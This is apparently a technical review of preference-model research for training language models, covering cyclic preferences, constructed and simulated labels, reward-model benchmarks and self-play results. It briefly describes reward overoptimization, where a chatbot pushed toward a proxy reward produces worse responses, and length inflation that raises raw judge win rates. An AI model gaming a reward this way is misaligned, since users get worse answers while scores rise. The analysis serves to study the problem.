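The single-verdict variant is a better test of keeping criteria apart, because the rest of the training is the same. Separate items improved the score by five points on Arena-Hard and by about four with style control. On AlpacaEval they made no difference, and with length control the single verdict scored 0.6 points higher, a gap too small to mean much. With a smaller, three-billion-parameter model, separate items scored higher on all four measures, including 20.94 to 7.4 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. So keeping the criteria apart usually helped, but the size of the benefit varied a great deal.

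The comparison also doesn't show why PROSPER helped. PROSPER has the judge assess each item separately, then trains on the weakest one. Separate assessment may make the judgements more accurate however they are used. Testing a variant that compared pairs on each item and averaged the results with equal weights would show whether focusing on the weakest item adds anything. If it doesn't, a developer could use the separate judgements without the game.

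Comparing PROSPER with the fixed-opponent variant is the closest test of what its adaptive opponent contributes. Against a fixed opponent, each response has one win rate per item, so the responses can't form a cycle on that item. PROSPER beat this variant on all four measures, by 0.6 to 4.2 points. This supports using an adaptive opponent, but it doesn't show that the gain came from prompts with cyclic preferences, because the scores include every prompt.

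In direct comparisons on new prompts, the judge preferred PROSPER's responses to the original model's about three quarters of the time, but the same judge had been used in training. The benchmarks in the table used a different judge, gpt5-mini. On five other benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, the average score fell slightly, from 72.55 to 71.70.

### What happens with constructed labels?

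A von Neumann winner is only as meaningful as the preferences that define it. If each label in the Mississippi Arts Center example from CyclicPreference counts as a win with probability 1, the von Neumann winner gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, even though C has the best average rating. If the researcher had compared B and C on honesty instead of truthfulness, C would have beaten both of the others and received a probability of 1, with the same responses and ratings.

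Reversing the whole cycle doesn't change these shares, because all the margins are equal, but it would change them if the labels also recorded how strong each preference is. Suppose the probability of each preference is σ of the rating gap, as if ratings were Bradley–Terry scores. The original cycle has gaps of three, two and three points, and gives A about 30%, B 35% and C 35%. The reverse cycle has gaps of two, one and two points, and gives A about 38%, B 23% and C 38%. The share of B, the response with the lowest average rating, therefore differs by 12 percentage points depending on which criterion the researcher used for which pair.

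The effect is just as large for the first ratings table in this reference. Of the 27 ways to assign criteria to pairs, nine produce a cycle, and all nine lead to an equal mixture of the three responses. In the other 18, one response gets all the probability, and each response does so in six cases. A researcher can therefore get four different training goals from one set of ratings. Nash learning and self-play would train towards whichever goal the labels define, because neither method uses the ratings.

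A Blackwell winner avoids this problem because it uses every criterion for every pair, so nobody has to assign criteria to pairs. Suppose the response rated higher on a criterion always wins on that criterion, and the goal is the highest guaranteed win rate on the worst criterion. The Mississippi example then gives an equal mixture again, which guarantees a win rate of only one sixth. C's better average makes no difference, because A is the best response for honesty and B for truthfulness, and the method protects against the worst case on each.

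However, the researcher still chooses which criteria to include. If truthfulness is left out, B no longer leads on any criterion, and its share falls from one third to zero, while A and C get half each. The four CyclicPreference data sets differ in this choice. Training on a weighted total of the ratings also requires a judgement about what matters, but that judgement is explicit in the weights.

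## What justifies a synthetic preference setup?

Labels whose best response depends on the combination rule are a poor guide to what people want, but researchers also construct labels for other reasons, and each reason makes different demands:

| Use | What success shows | What the labels need |
|---|---|---|
| Representing a structure | a model can fit the structure | only the structure |
| Recovering a known answer | a method finds the answer under the stated assumptions | an answer fixed in advance |
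| Varying the conflict | how results change as conflict grows | a setting that changes conflict and little else |
| Standing in for people | how a method would do on people's preferences | evidence that people's labels lead to similar results |

Showing that a model can represent a structure requires no realism, so the GPM's 100% on CyclicPreference is enough for that.

Tests with a known answer are most informative when a method fails. Swamy and colleagues knew the von Neumann winner of their simulated populations, so they could see that a method based on a reward model had failed to find it. A method that passes such a test may still fail on preferences that break the simulation's assumptions.

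A researcher could vary the conflict by mixing cycles of three responses with triples that have a consistent order. If a share s of the triples are cycles, a model that gives one score per response can match at most 1 − s/3 of the labels, which is 98.3% when 5% of triples are cycles and 90% when 30% are. Such an experiment can show what share of cycles makes a GPM worth using, but not how common cycles are in real preferences.

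Only the last use needs evidence about people. It is also the easiest use to make by accident, as Zhang and colleagues did when they called their labels human-provided.

### Simulated users with one criterion each

Research on personalized chatbots often relies on simulated users. Poddar, Wan and colleagues built two data sets of simulated users to test a reward model called VPL in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). VPL computes a vector from a few of a user's earlier labels and calculates the reward from that vector and the response, so the same response can get different rewards for different users.

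The simpler data set, Pets, has one prompt, which asks for text about a pet. GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. One group of simulated users ranks the animals in the order birds, dogs, cats, rabbits, and the other ranks them birds, cats, dogs, rabbits. The groups disagree on only one of the six comparisons between animals.

Poddar and colleagues call Pets a didactic test, and it is a good one because the right answer is obvious. VPL got every label right. A Bradley–Terry reward model got 94.9% of all labels right, but only 63.3% of those comparing dogs with cats. Its overall score is high because the groups rarely disagree. If one group supplied 70% of the labels, a model that always sided with it would score 95% overall while ignoring everyone else's preferences.

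The other data set, UltraFeedback-P, reuses GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback. Each simulated user prefers the response with the higher rating on one criterion. UF-P-2 has one user for helpfulness and one for honesty, and UF-P-4 has one user for each of the four criteria.

### What happens when only disagreements remain?

For UF-P-2, Poddar and colleagues started with about 64,000 pairs of responses and removed those on which the two users agreed or had no preference, which left about 4,000 pairs (6%). The two users label each remaining pair in opposite ways, so a model that ignores the user can get only half the labels right.

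The results follow this design. With the small language model GPT-2, the Bradley–Terry reward model scored 49.8% and VPL 74.8%. The 25-point gap shows that VPL can adapt to the user, but the gap would be much smaller on the original pairs. If VPL gained 25 points on the 6% of pairs that divide the users, and nothing on the rest, its overall accuracy would rise by about 1.6 points. (The gain would be somewhat larger if one left out the ties.)

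The filter also makes it easier to identify the user. Every label in UF-P-2 distinguishes the two users, whereas most labels in ordinary data reveal little because both users would have given the same one. VPL also draws the labels that describe a user from a fixed pool of 100 pairs, or 16 in the experiment with the larger model Llama 2, so it could memorise which answers in the pool belong to which user. It would still have the harder task of predicting which new responses the user prefers.

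Keeping only disagreements may also concentrate rating errors. Suppose the same response were always both more helpful and more honest, but GPT-4's ratings favoured the wrong response on 3% of pairs for each criterion, with errors independent between the two. The two users would then disagree on 5.8% of pairs, about the share that UF-P-2 keeps, and every disagreement would be an error. Random errors can't explain all of UF-P-2, because no model could predict them on new pairs, and VPL got about three quarters of the labels right. But removing the 94% of pairs on which the users agree can still make a small error rate much larger.

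UF-P-4 has a looser filter, which removes pairs on which all four users agree and then each user's ties, leaving about 7,500 pairs per user. VPL's lead over the Bradley–Terry model was smaller there, with VPL scoring 61.5% and the Bradley–Terry model 53.5%.

### Ten thousand users, at most four opinions

Choi, Cho and colleagues (*CoPL*, 2025) used the same simulated preferences to study chatbots with many users who each provide few labels. They created 10,000 users and split them equally among the groups. Each user had 8 labels in the two-group version or 16 in the four-group version, either exactly or on average. The labels came from a set of 25,993 pairs.

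The two-group version is named after UF-P-2 but built from UF-P-4, so it contains many pairs on which the helpfulness and honesty groups agree. The paper reports that a plain reward model is 74.5% accurate on pairs where the groups agree, 49.9% on pairs where they disagree, and 61.8% on all pairs. These figures imply that the groups disagree on about 52% of the pairs. That fits the counts for UltraFeedback-P, where the helpfulness and honesty users should disagree on about 4,000 of each user's 7,500 pairs.

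The amount of conflict therefore differs greatly between data sets that all have two groups of users:

| Data | Pairs that divide the groups | Ceiling for a model that ignores the user |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback before filtering | about 6% | 97% |
| Pets | 17% | 92% |
| CoPL, two groups | about 52% | 74% |
| UF-P-2 | 100% | 50% |

(The ceilings assume groups of equal size and ignore ties.) An accuracy of 70% would be poor on Pets and impressive on UF-P-2.

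In this setting, VPL scored 50.3% on pairs that divide the groups, no better than guessing, compared with about 75% on UF-P-2. The two papers used different language models, but this setting also makes users harder to identify, because labels could come from any of thousands of pairs instead of a small fixed pool, and about half of them didn't distinguish the two groups.

CoPL, the new method, first links users to the responses they preferred or rejected, as a film recommender links viewers to films. This step uses no text, and it predicted users' missing labels with 84.8% accuracy for two groups and 90.0% for four. The reward model, which then judged unfamiliar responses, reached only 63.8% and 62.6%, so most of the difficulty lay in evaluating the text of the responses.

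The simulation makes the linking step unusually easy because all the users in a group have identical preferences. The four-group version has 2,500 copies of each of four users. Real people who care about honesty would still disagree about which answer is more honest, so the recommender would have less information to work with.

Even a model that knew each user's group and trained on all of that group's labels scored only 64.5% for two groups and 61.5% for four. Choi and colleagues suggest that their language model was too small to pick up subtle differences between responses. Rating errors could also have contributed. But Poddar and colleagues reached 77% when they trained and tested on the honesty user alone, so that user's labels can't be mostly noise.

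A simulated user doesn't have to represent a criterion. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) used eight publicly available reward models to label UltraFeedback pairs, treating each model as a separate user. The models' disagreements come from how their developers trained them, so the researchers had less control over the conflict between users. But none of these users can have cyclic preferences, since each is a reward model.

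### Two earlier setups with a known answer

Research on reward models has also used simulated preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies what happens when a chatbot is optimized too hard for a high reward. A reward model only approximates people's preferences, so beyond some point the reward keeps rising while the responses get worse. Finding that point with human labels would have required a great many labels.

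"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response with the higher gold score. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and selected responses that the smaller models scored highly. They then used the gold scores to check whether the responses had really improved.

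One method of selection was to generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score. The gold score then followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls after that. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000, so the test was a genuine prediction.

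The gold score is correct by definition, so the setup is well suited to studying how errors in a learned reward model grow. But the labels exactly follow a single score for each response, so they can't contain cycles or mistakes. The experiment therefore can't show how cyclic preferences affect a reward model, or at what point a chatbot trained on people's labels would start to get worse.

The method is still in use. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model based on Llama 3.3 and up to 300,000 comparisons. It also varied the label noise and found that a different formula fitted well at different noise levels. It calls this a real-world annotation setup, although all the preferences come from the gold model.

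*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) aimed to simulate human labelers well enough to replace them while researchers develop training methods. With a single prompt, GPT-4 agreed with human labels 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (66%). The simulation was still misleading. GPT-4 with one prompt is more consistent than human labelers, and training methods behaved differently with its labels than they did with human labels, especially when training pursued the reward too far.

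Dubois and colleagues created 13 simulated annotators from several language models and prompts, and reversed a random 25% of the labels. The reversals must have lowered agreement with people. If a judge agrees with people 65% of the time, reversing a random quarter of its labels lowers this to 57.5%. But the reversals made the simulation more realistic in the respect that mattered, so a high agreement rate is not enough to show that simulated labels can stand in for human ones.

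One study tested its whole simulation procedure by training the same methods on simulated labels and on human labels for 10,000 prompts, then comparing the resulting rankings of methods. The rank correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 excluding models that were not trained in the study. Researchers could therefore rely on the simulation to find which of the tested methods works best. However, the best training settings did not carry over from simulated to human labels.

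This success doesn't extend to cycles, because the simulation has only two responses per prompt and its preferences come from an assumed hidden reward. Applying the same 25% reversal rate to triples of responses with a clear order would make about 19% of the triples cyclic, entirely because of noise.

### Testing simulated preferences on volunteers

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a more direct test. Its method, PReF, learned from synthetic data which features of responses people might care about. Twenty-eight volunteers then each compared 15 pairs of responses, and PReF used their choices to estimate how much each feature mattered to them. In 15 more pairs, the volunteers chose between an ordinary GPT-4o response and a version tailored to their preferences. They preferred the tailored version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

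So features learned from synthetic data were useful for real people, at least in this small sample. But the rewritten responses might have been better for everyone, regardless of whom they were tailored to. Showing volunteers some responses tailored to a different person would test whether the tailoring mattered.

This test supports a method that adapts to individual users, but it doesn't show that the simulated users disagreed as often as real ones, or about the same things. Poddar and colleagues call the lack of realistic data from diverse users a key limitation of their work.

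### Can AI ratings be trusted on separate criteria?

AI ratings can be plainly wrong. Lee and colleagues found a question in UltraFeedback about who sings "Jim Dandy" in the film *Overboard*. One of the four responses gave only the correct name, LaVern Baker, and got an average rating of 2.75. A response that named Cher got 3.25, and one that named a Mr. Featherstone got 3.0.

Another score, based on how closely each response resembled an answer from GPT-4o, ranked the correct response first. Lee and colleagues then trained a chatbot on the 1% of data where the ratings and this score agreed least, once with each kind of label. The chatbot trained on the score's labels did better on only six of eight measures, mostly by small margins, although they write that these labels were consistently better. The experiment confirms that some ratings are doubtful but doesn't give an error rate for the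 whole data set.

Errors in GPT-4's ratings do no harm when researchers only want to see whether a model can fit the labels, or when they want a test with a known answer, since the simulated honesty user prefers whatever GPT-4 rated as more honest. The errors matter when the simulated user is supposed to resemble a person who values honesty.

Another worry is that ratings on different criteria may be nearly the same. Teachers who like an essay's argument may also overrate its grammar, a bias psychologists call the halo effect. To avoid this, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has LLM judges assess one criterion at a time. If GPT-4's ratings have a strong halo effect, the users based on its honesty and helpfulness ratings will seldom disagree, and many of their disagreements may be due to chance.

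A high correlation between criteria doesn't prove a halo, because good essays tend to be good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found raw correlations of 0.48 to 0.79 between criteria in LLM judges' essay scores. After a statistical adjustment for essay quality, the correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across 12 judges. Eight of the 12 were below the value for the human raters with the strongest halo. But the human figures changed greatly with the details of the adjustment, so the results don't show whether LLM judges have a stronger halo than people in general. People could check UltraFeedback directly by rating a sample of its responses on the same criteria.

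### Does the selection create the effect?

UF-P-2 contains only disagreements because its developers removed everything else, just as CyclicPreference contains only cycles, so neither dataset is evidence that conflict is common. Selecting for conflict is still a reasonable way to test how models handle it. A test on 4,000 random UltraFeedback pairs would include only about 250 on which the helpfulness and honesty users disagree, and the average could hide a real improvement on those. The solution is to report results for both the pairs where users disagree and the pairs where they agree, as Choi and colleagues do for their two-group data, and to give the share of each in the original data.

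Selecting criteria causes more problems when the selection depends on the result, as when a researcher chooses the criterion for each pair after seeing the ratings. Researchers can avoid this by setting the selection rule before they see the ratings.

### People don't judge by one criterion

Hardly anyone cares only about honesty. A more realistic simulation would give each user a mixture of criteria, and this changes how often users disagree. Suppose one user gives honesty a weight of w and helpfulness 1 − w, and the other does the reverse. Response A leads on honesty by h points and B leads on helpfulness by e points. If w is more than one half, the users disagree only when

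(1 − w)/w < h/e < w/(1 − w).

If one user gives honesty weight w and helpfulness weight 1 − w, and the other does the reverse, how often they disagree depends on w. When response A is more honest and response B is more helpful, users with w = 1 always disagree. With w = 0.7, they disagree only if the honesty gap is between 0.43 and 2.33 times the helpfulness gap. For example, both choose A if it leads by three points on honesty and B leads by one on helpfulness. The users in UltraFeedback-P have w = 1, which produces the most conflict these ratings allow.

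A researcher can reduce the conflict gradually by lowering w from 1 towards one half, without changing any responses or ratings. If a personalized reward model helps only when w is close to 1, it may not help much with real users.

Overall judgements may also be better for training than judgements based on detailed criteria. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had a language model label responses in six ways and trained a chatbot on each set of labels. Asking for one overall score per response led to an average benchmark result of 43.45, against 40.33 for comparing pairs with detailed guidelines. Most of that gap has other causes, because adding detailed guidelines to an otherwise similar pairwise method lowered the result by only 0.9 points. The study used benchmarks rather than people's verdicts, so it doesn't show how people weigh criteria. But it suggests that splitting a judgement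 into criteria makes the labels less useful for training, and a synthetic setup built on separate ratings may have the same problem.

### What should a paper report?

Readers need to know the exact rule for combining the criteria, including how it treats ties. They also need to know who or what chose the criterion for each pair, and whether that choice was made before anyone looked at the ratings. For a constructed cycle, the rule should also determine the direction, since some ratings support a cycle in either direction.

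They also need the number of pairs or triples before and after each filter. The 6% for UF-P-2 is more informative about the likely benefit of personalization than the accuracy on the pairs kept after filtering.

Agreement with human labels can mean that people judge a label correct for its stated criterion, as they did for a sample of the RPR data, or that the label matches the response they prefer overall. A label can have the first kind of agreement without the second, and only the second supports using the labels in place of people's preferences. About 400 human comparisons are enough to estimate the agreement rate to within five percentage points. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) sets a good example by cross-tabulating the verdicts of an LLM judge and of people for 2,830 pairs, with ties counted separately, which shows what kinds of disagreement occur and how often.

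Finally, a paper should include a control without the constructed structure. Poddar and colleagues trained both reward models on a single simulated user, so VPL had no differences between users to adapt to. The Bradley–Terry model scored 77.04% and VPL 77.16%, so VPL's advantage on UF-P-2 comes from handling different users.

Three of the data sets discussed here compare as follows:

| | Combination rule | Share kept | Agreement with people | Control |
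|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback-P | one criterion per user | about 6% for two users | not measured | one user |
| CoPL's data | one criterion per user | not stated | not measured | separate results for pairs without conflict |
| CyclicPreference | one criterion per pair, direction unspecified | not stated | not measured | none |

For CyclicPreference, a suitable control would keep the same responses but label each pair by the average rating, which can't produce a cycle. If the GPM and the Bradley–Terry model did equally well on those labels, the gap between them on the original labels would come from the cycles. If the GPM still led by a wide margin, part of its advantage would have another cause, such as better training settings.

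## Do results on constructed cycles carry over to natural preference data?

The GPM beat the Bradley–Terry model by 37 to 50 points on constructed cycles, but its lead on ordinary benchmarks is much smaller and sometimes disappears. Zhang and colleagues trained one set of GPMs on their cycles and another on ordinary comparisons, and they report testing the first set only on cycles. The benchmarks can therefore show whether the GPM's design is useful on ordinary data, but not whether learning constructed cycles helps a model predict what people prefer.

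### A lead that shrank

For the ordinary comparisons, Zhang and colleagues used a public collection of about 80,000 labelled pairs from Skywork, which develops reward models. They tested the trained models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model picks the better of two responses to each prompt. Its four sections cover ordinary chat, chat with trick questions, safety and reasoning.

In 2026, HRC's developers trained all the models again, starting from the same two language models. They tested them on RewardBench and on a harder successor, RewardBench 2. These are the average scores:

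| Test | Language model | Bradley–Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, original | Gemma-2B | 74.85 | 80.33, 80.43, 82.29, 81.00 | – |
| RewardBench, original | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.56 | 91.37, 91.60, 91.86, 91.90 | – |
| RewardBench, retrained | Gemma-2B | 79.76 | 80.99, 80.79 | 82.20, 81.78 |
| RewardBench, retrained | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.46 | 91.14, 91.08 | 91.84, 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, retrained | Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 55.32, 56.40 | 57.63, 57.12 |
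| RewardBench 2, retrained | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08, 69.69 | 70.95, 70.67 |

(Where a cell has several figures, they are for models with one plane, two planes and so on.)

Zhang and colleagues report gains of 7.44 points with Gemma and 1.34 with Llama. Both figures compare the best of four GPMs with a single Bradley–Terry model, which gives the GPM more chances to score well. For the GPM with one plane, the gains were 5.48 and 0.81 points.

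Most of the Gemma gain disappeared in the retraining. The GPMs with one and two planes scored almost the same as before, but the Bradley–Terry model improved by 4.91 points, and by 14 points on the ordinary chat section. The GPM's lead fell to 1.23 points. So the original gap mostly reflects an unusually weak Bradley–Terry model.

The low Gemma score may be due to a training setting. Zhang and colleagues divided the GPM's scores by 0.1, a value tuned on validation data, but they give the Bradley–Terry loss without this factor. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* used 0.1 for every model. A reward model can compensate for the missing factor by learning larger rewards, but the rewards may not grow enough in about 5,000 small updates. But the Bradley–Terry model built on Llama scored about the same in both papers, so the low Gemma score could also be the result of one unlucky training run.

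### RewardBench 2

In RewardBench 2, the model usually has to pick the best of four responses. The GPM has no clear advantage over the Bradley–Terry model here. With Llama, both GPMs scored lower, one by only 0.02 points. With Gemma, one GPM scored lower and the other higher.

Both versions of HRC beat every Bradley–Terry model and GPM in the retraining, on both benchmarks and with both language models. This consistency is some evidence for HRC, but it comes from only four HRC models, because the two benchmarks tested the same trained models. On RewardBench 2, the HRC versions beat the Bradley–Terry model by 1.2 to 1.7 points with Gemma and 0.6 to 0.9 with Llama.

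The abstract of *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* singles out the Ties domain, where several answers are equally correct and the model has to rate all of them above the wrong ones. The paper's lay summary makes the broader claim that HRC excels at "ambiguous or conflicting preferences", but equally correct answers aren't conflicting preferences. With Llama, HRC scored 74.51% on Ties and the Bradley–Terry model scored 73.53%. All the scores printed for this domain are multiples of 1/102, so it apparently contains 102 prompts, which makes HRC's lead one prompt with Llama and two with Gemma.

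Neither paper reports error bars or repeated training runs with different random seeds. The scores imply that the six domains of RewardBench 2 have between 102 and 495 prompts each. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the prompts, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of about 0.9 points from the choice of prompts alone. Differences between training runs would add to this.

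HRC's ablations, which remove one component at a time, suggest that small differences in score are hard to interpret. The highest Llama score on RewardBench 2, 71.25, came from an HRC model without the fixed vector length. The full model with the same number of planes scored 70.67. Either the fixed length lowers the score there, or a difference of about half a point could be due to chance.

### Can these benchmarks show a benefit from cycles?

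RewardBench has one preferred and one rejected response per prompt, so its labels can't form a cycle. In most of RewardBench 2, one correct response should beat three incorrect ones, and it doesn't matter how the incorrect ones compare with each other. A reward model can satisfy all these labels by scoring correct responses 1 and incorrect ones 0. The same scores also satisfy the labels in the Ties subset.

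A Bradley–Terry model can therefore score up to 100% on both benchmarks, but at most 66.7% on a constructed cycle of three. Being able to represent cycles can't directly raise a GPM's score on either benchmark, and it can lower its score on RewardBench 2, because a GPM that puts the correct response in a cycle with two wrong ones no longer ranks it first.

Cycles in the training data could still give a GPM an indirect advantage. A Bradley–Terry model can't fit every label in a cycle, and compromising between them might distort what it learns about other responses. A GPM could fit the cycle and avoid the distortion. But a cycle requires at least three comparisons among responses to the same prompt, and neither paper reports how many pairs the Skywork data contains per prompt. The data set is public, so anyone could count them.

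Even if every prompt has only one pair, similar conflicts might occur across prompts. Labelers might prefer the detailed answer to the accurate one on one prompt, the accurate answer to the polite one on another, and the polite answer to the detailed one on a third. No fixed set of scores for detail, accuracy and politeness fits all three choices. A Bradley–Terry model can fit them by scoring these qualities differently on each prompt, but a GPM might learn the pattern more easily and apply it to new prompts. This is the best argument that modeling cycles could improve results on RewardBench, but neither paper tests it.

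The successor to the Skywork data would be a poor place to look for this effect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes cycles as clusters of inconsistent labels over similar prompts and responses. Its developers correct or down-weight these labels when they contradict a reward model that agrees with human-verified data. They suggest training cyclic models on the resulting data as future work, but their filter will already have removed some of the cycles those models would need.

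Two simple checks on the existing models would help answer this question. RewardBench 2 has four responses for most prompts, so researchers could count how often a trained GPM predicts a cycle among them. If it hardly ever does, a single score per response could reproduce nearly all of its predictions. Researchers could also test HRC on the benchmark with its reward term alone, after moving the ranking information out of the cyclic term as described earlier. If the result stays the same, the cyclic term contributes nothing to it.

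### What else could explain the gains?

The GPM differs from the Bradley–Terry model in several ways besides its ability to represent cycles.

It has extra parameters, though few compared with the billions in the language model. More importantly, the scale gate lets it weight its planes differently for each prompt. The Llama model with four planes scored 90.59 on RewardBench without the gate, almost the same as the Bradley–Terry model's 90.56, and 91.90 with it. The gate may therefore account for much of the reported gain, but it isn't always necessary, since a two-plane model with neither the gate nor the fixed vector length scored 91.56.

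A reward model can also have a gate, giving each response several scores and adding them up with weights that depend only on the prompt. Such a model can't represent cycles, so if it matched the GPM, the GPM's gain would come from adapting the weights to the prompt.

The fixed vector length limits how large a score can become, which may reduce overconfidence. The GPM's score also follows the sine of the angle between two arrows in a plane instead of a simple difference, even when the arrows form no cycle. This way of turning differences between responses into probabilities might fit the training data better even if every preference is transitive.

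The same caution applies to statistical models outside machine learning. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) proposes a model that, like the GPM, uses a low-dimensional skew-symmetric table. It reports that this model outperforms the Bradley–Terry model in simulations and on real data, but a better fit is not enough to show that the data contains cycles.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 versions of the GPM with Llama, varying the number of planes, the gate and the fixed length. The best version scored 91.90, but the average was 91.03, only 0.47 points above the Bradley–Terry model, and three versions scored below the Bradley–Terry model. A fair comparison would require tuning both models equally and choosing the settings before looking at the test scores.

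### Do GPMs train better chatbots?

Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to train a chatbot, Llama3-8B-it, in three rounds of self-play. The training method was either SPPO, which uses each response's average probability of winning, or GPO, which uses its average score.

These are the chatbot's win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the third round, raw and corrected for length, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge:

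| Preference model and method | Raw, Bradley–Terry | Raw, GPM | Corrected, Bradley–Terry | Corrected, GPM | Extra length with GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, SPPO | 42.12 | 45.61 | 40.01 | 36.06 | 17% |
| Gemma-2B, GPO | 44.20 | 48.25 | 42.21 | 37.74 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SPPO | 40.92 | 41.64 | 42.55 | 39.45 | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPO | 38.56 | 41.54 | 40.37 | 38.98 | 65% |

In all four settings, the GPM has the higher raw win rate but the lower corrected rate. The pattern is the same with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the GPM recognises the value of comprehensive answers, and that the correction may penalize this. But the chatbot with responses 65% longer also did worst on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, scoring 7.54 out of 10, down from 8.03 before any of this training. In this case, the extra length doesn't seem to reflect better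 quality.

After one round of training with a version of GPO that adjusts for length, the corrected win rates were 45.55 with the GPM and 45.51 with the Bradley–Terry model.

Cycles are unlikely to affect these results much. GPO gives each response its average score against all the sampled responses, including itself. That average is exactly the transitive part of the decomposition that HRC is based on, computed for those responses. The cyclic part averages zero for every response, so it drops out of the training signal in that round. (With SPPO, which averages probabilities, the cancellation isn't always exact.) Cycles can still matter across rounds, because the chatbot's responses and their opponents change, but three rounds leave little time for that.

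### HRC's training schedule

HRC's developers trained a chatbot from the Llama 3 family with SPPO and with their own variant, DSPPO, which changes the weights of HRC's two terms between rounds. The AlpacaEval figures below include the length correction, and all are from the third round:

| Model and method | AlpacaEval, Gemma-2B | AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B | Arena-Hard, Gemma-2B | Arena-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B |
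|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.08 | 40.56 | 40.9 | 43.7 |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.25 | 41.14 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.00 | 40.62 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.75 | 41.90 | 46.8 | 44.7 |

This time the GPM's corrected win rate is slightly above the Bradley–Terry model's, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. With the same training method and Gemma as the preference model, HRC leads the Bradley–Terry model by about three points on both benchmarks. With Llama, its lead on AlpacaEval is 0.06 points.

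DSPPO did best in all four columns. In round t it uses the score

(1 + λ/√t) · (reward term) + (1 − λ/√t) · (cyclic term),

with λ = 1 by default. The cyclic term therefore has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. The reward term's weight is 2 at first and never falls below 1.58. So the best chatbots came from training that ignored the cyclic term in one round and used less than half of it in the other two.

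The developers also tried other values of λ with the Llama preference model. With λ = 2, the weight of the cyclic term is negative in every round, so training works against the cyclic preferences the model has learned. The corrected win rate was still 40.15, compared with 40.62 when both terms had their normal weight. The reward term's weight also rises with λ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cyclic term. The paper doesn't include a run with the reward term alone or a Bradley–Terry model with the same schedule of larger weights, either of which would help.

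The paper checks its judge more carefully. GPT-4o-mini agreed with one human annotator on 88% of 500 pairs, and three different GPT judges ranked the chatbots in the same order. This supports the comparison of these chatbots, but it doesn't show that the ranking would be the same if the developers trained them again.

### An experiment that could settle the question

An experiment on natural cycles would have to start from people's overall verdicts on at least three responses per prompt:

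1. Draw ordinary user prompts at random and have different chatbots write three responses to each, without selecting for conflicting strengths.
2. Ask the same people to compare all three pairs and pick the better response overall. Repeat the comparisons in a later session, with the order swapped and other prompts in between.
3. Divide the prompts into training and test sets, keeping all the responses to a prompt together.
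4. Train every type of model on the same labels and from the same language model, with equal effort spent on tuning and at least five random seeds each.

The test should include the Bradley–Terry model, GPMs with one and two planes, HRC, and a model that processes both responses together, such as PairRM. Adding the reward model with a gate would show what the gate contributes. The test should also include a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, because Chawla and colleagues used one to recover several consistent rankings from choices that looked cyclic when pooled.

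Researchers should use half of the repeated verdicts on the test prompts to find the cycles and the other half to score the models. Otherwise, many of the cycles they select will be chance results. They should also report every triple, including those that can't be cyclic. *LFQA-HP-1M* treats a triple as untestable if B beats both A and C, because no result between A and C could then complete a cycle. If each verdict were a coin flip, a quarter of all triples would be cyclic, but a third of those left after this exclusion would be.

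If 5% of the 1,000 triples in a test set are stable cycles, even a perfect model could beat the best possible single scores by only 1.7 points overall. With 3,000 comparisons, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points if the two models differ on 10% of them. Testing on only the 50 cyclic triples is more direct. A GPM that always predicts a cycle would have to get the direction right in about 40 of them to clearly beat the best possible single scores.

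If the GPM led by the same margin on triples without a cycle, something other than its ability to represent cycles would explain its advantage. If it led only on stable cycles, and the reward model with a gate showed no such lead, that would be good evidence that representing cycles helps. If the mixture of Bradley–Terry models did equally well, disagreement between consistent rankings would be enough to explain the result.

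Training labels would be the main cost. LLM judges could supply them, since their overall verdicts also contain cycles. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 judges on responses from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and found a 10.8% rate of intransitive preferences for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. People would still have to supply the test labels.

A smaller study could test the constructed labels. People would compare pairs of responses from the CyclicPreference triples and say which is better overall, without seeing the ratings. With 300 triples, three pairs per triple and five people per pair, this would take 4,500 judgements. Coin flips would match all three labels of a triple one time in eight. If people's majority choices did no better, a model that scores 100% on CyclicPreference would have learned cycles that people don't share.
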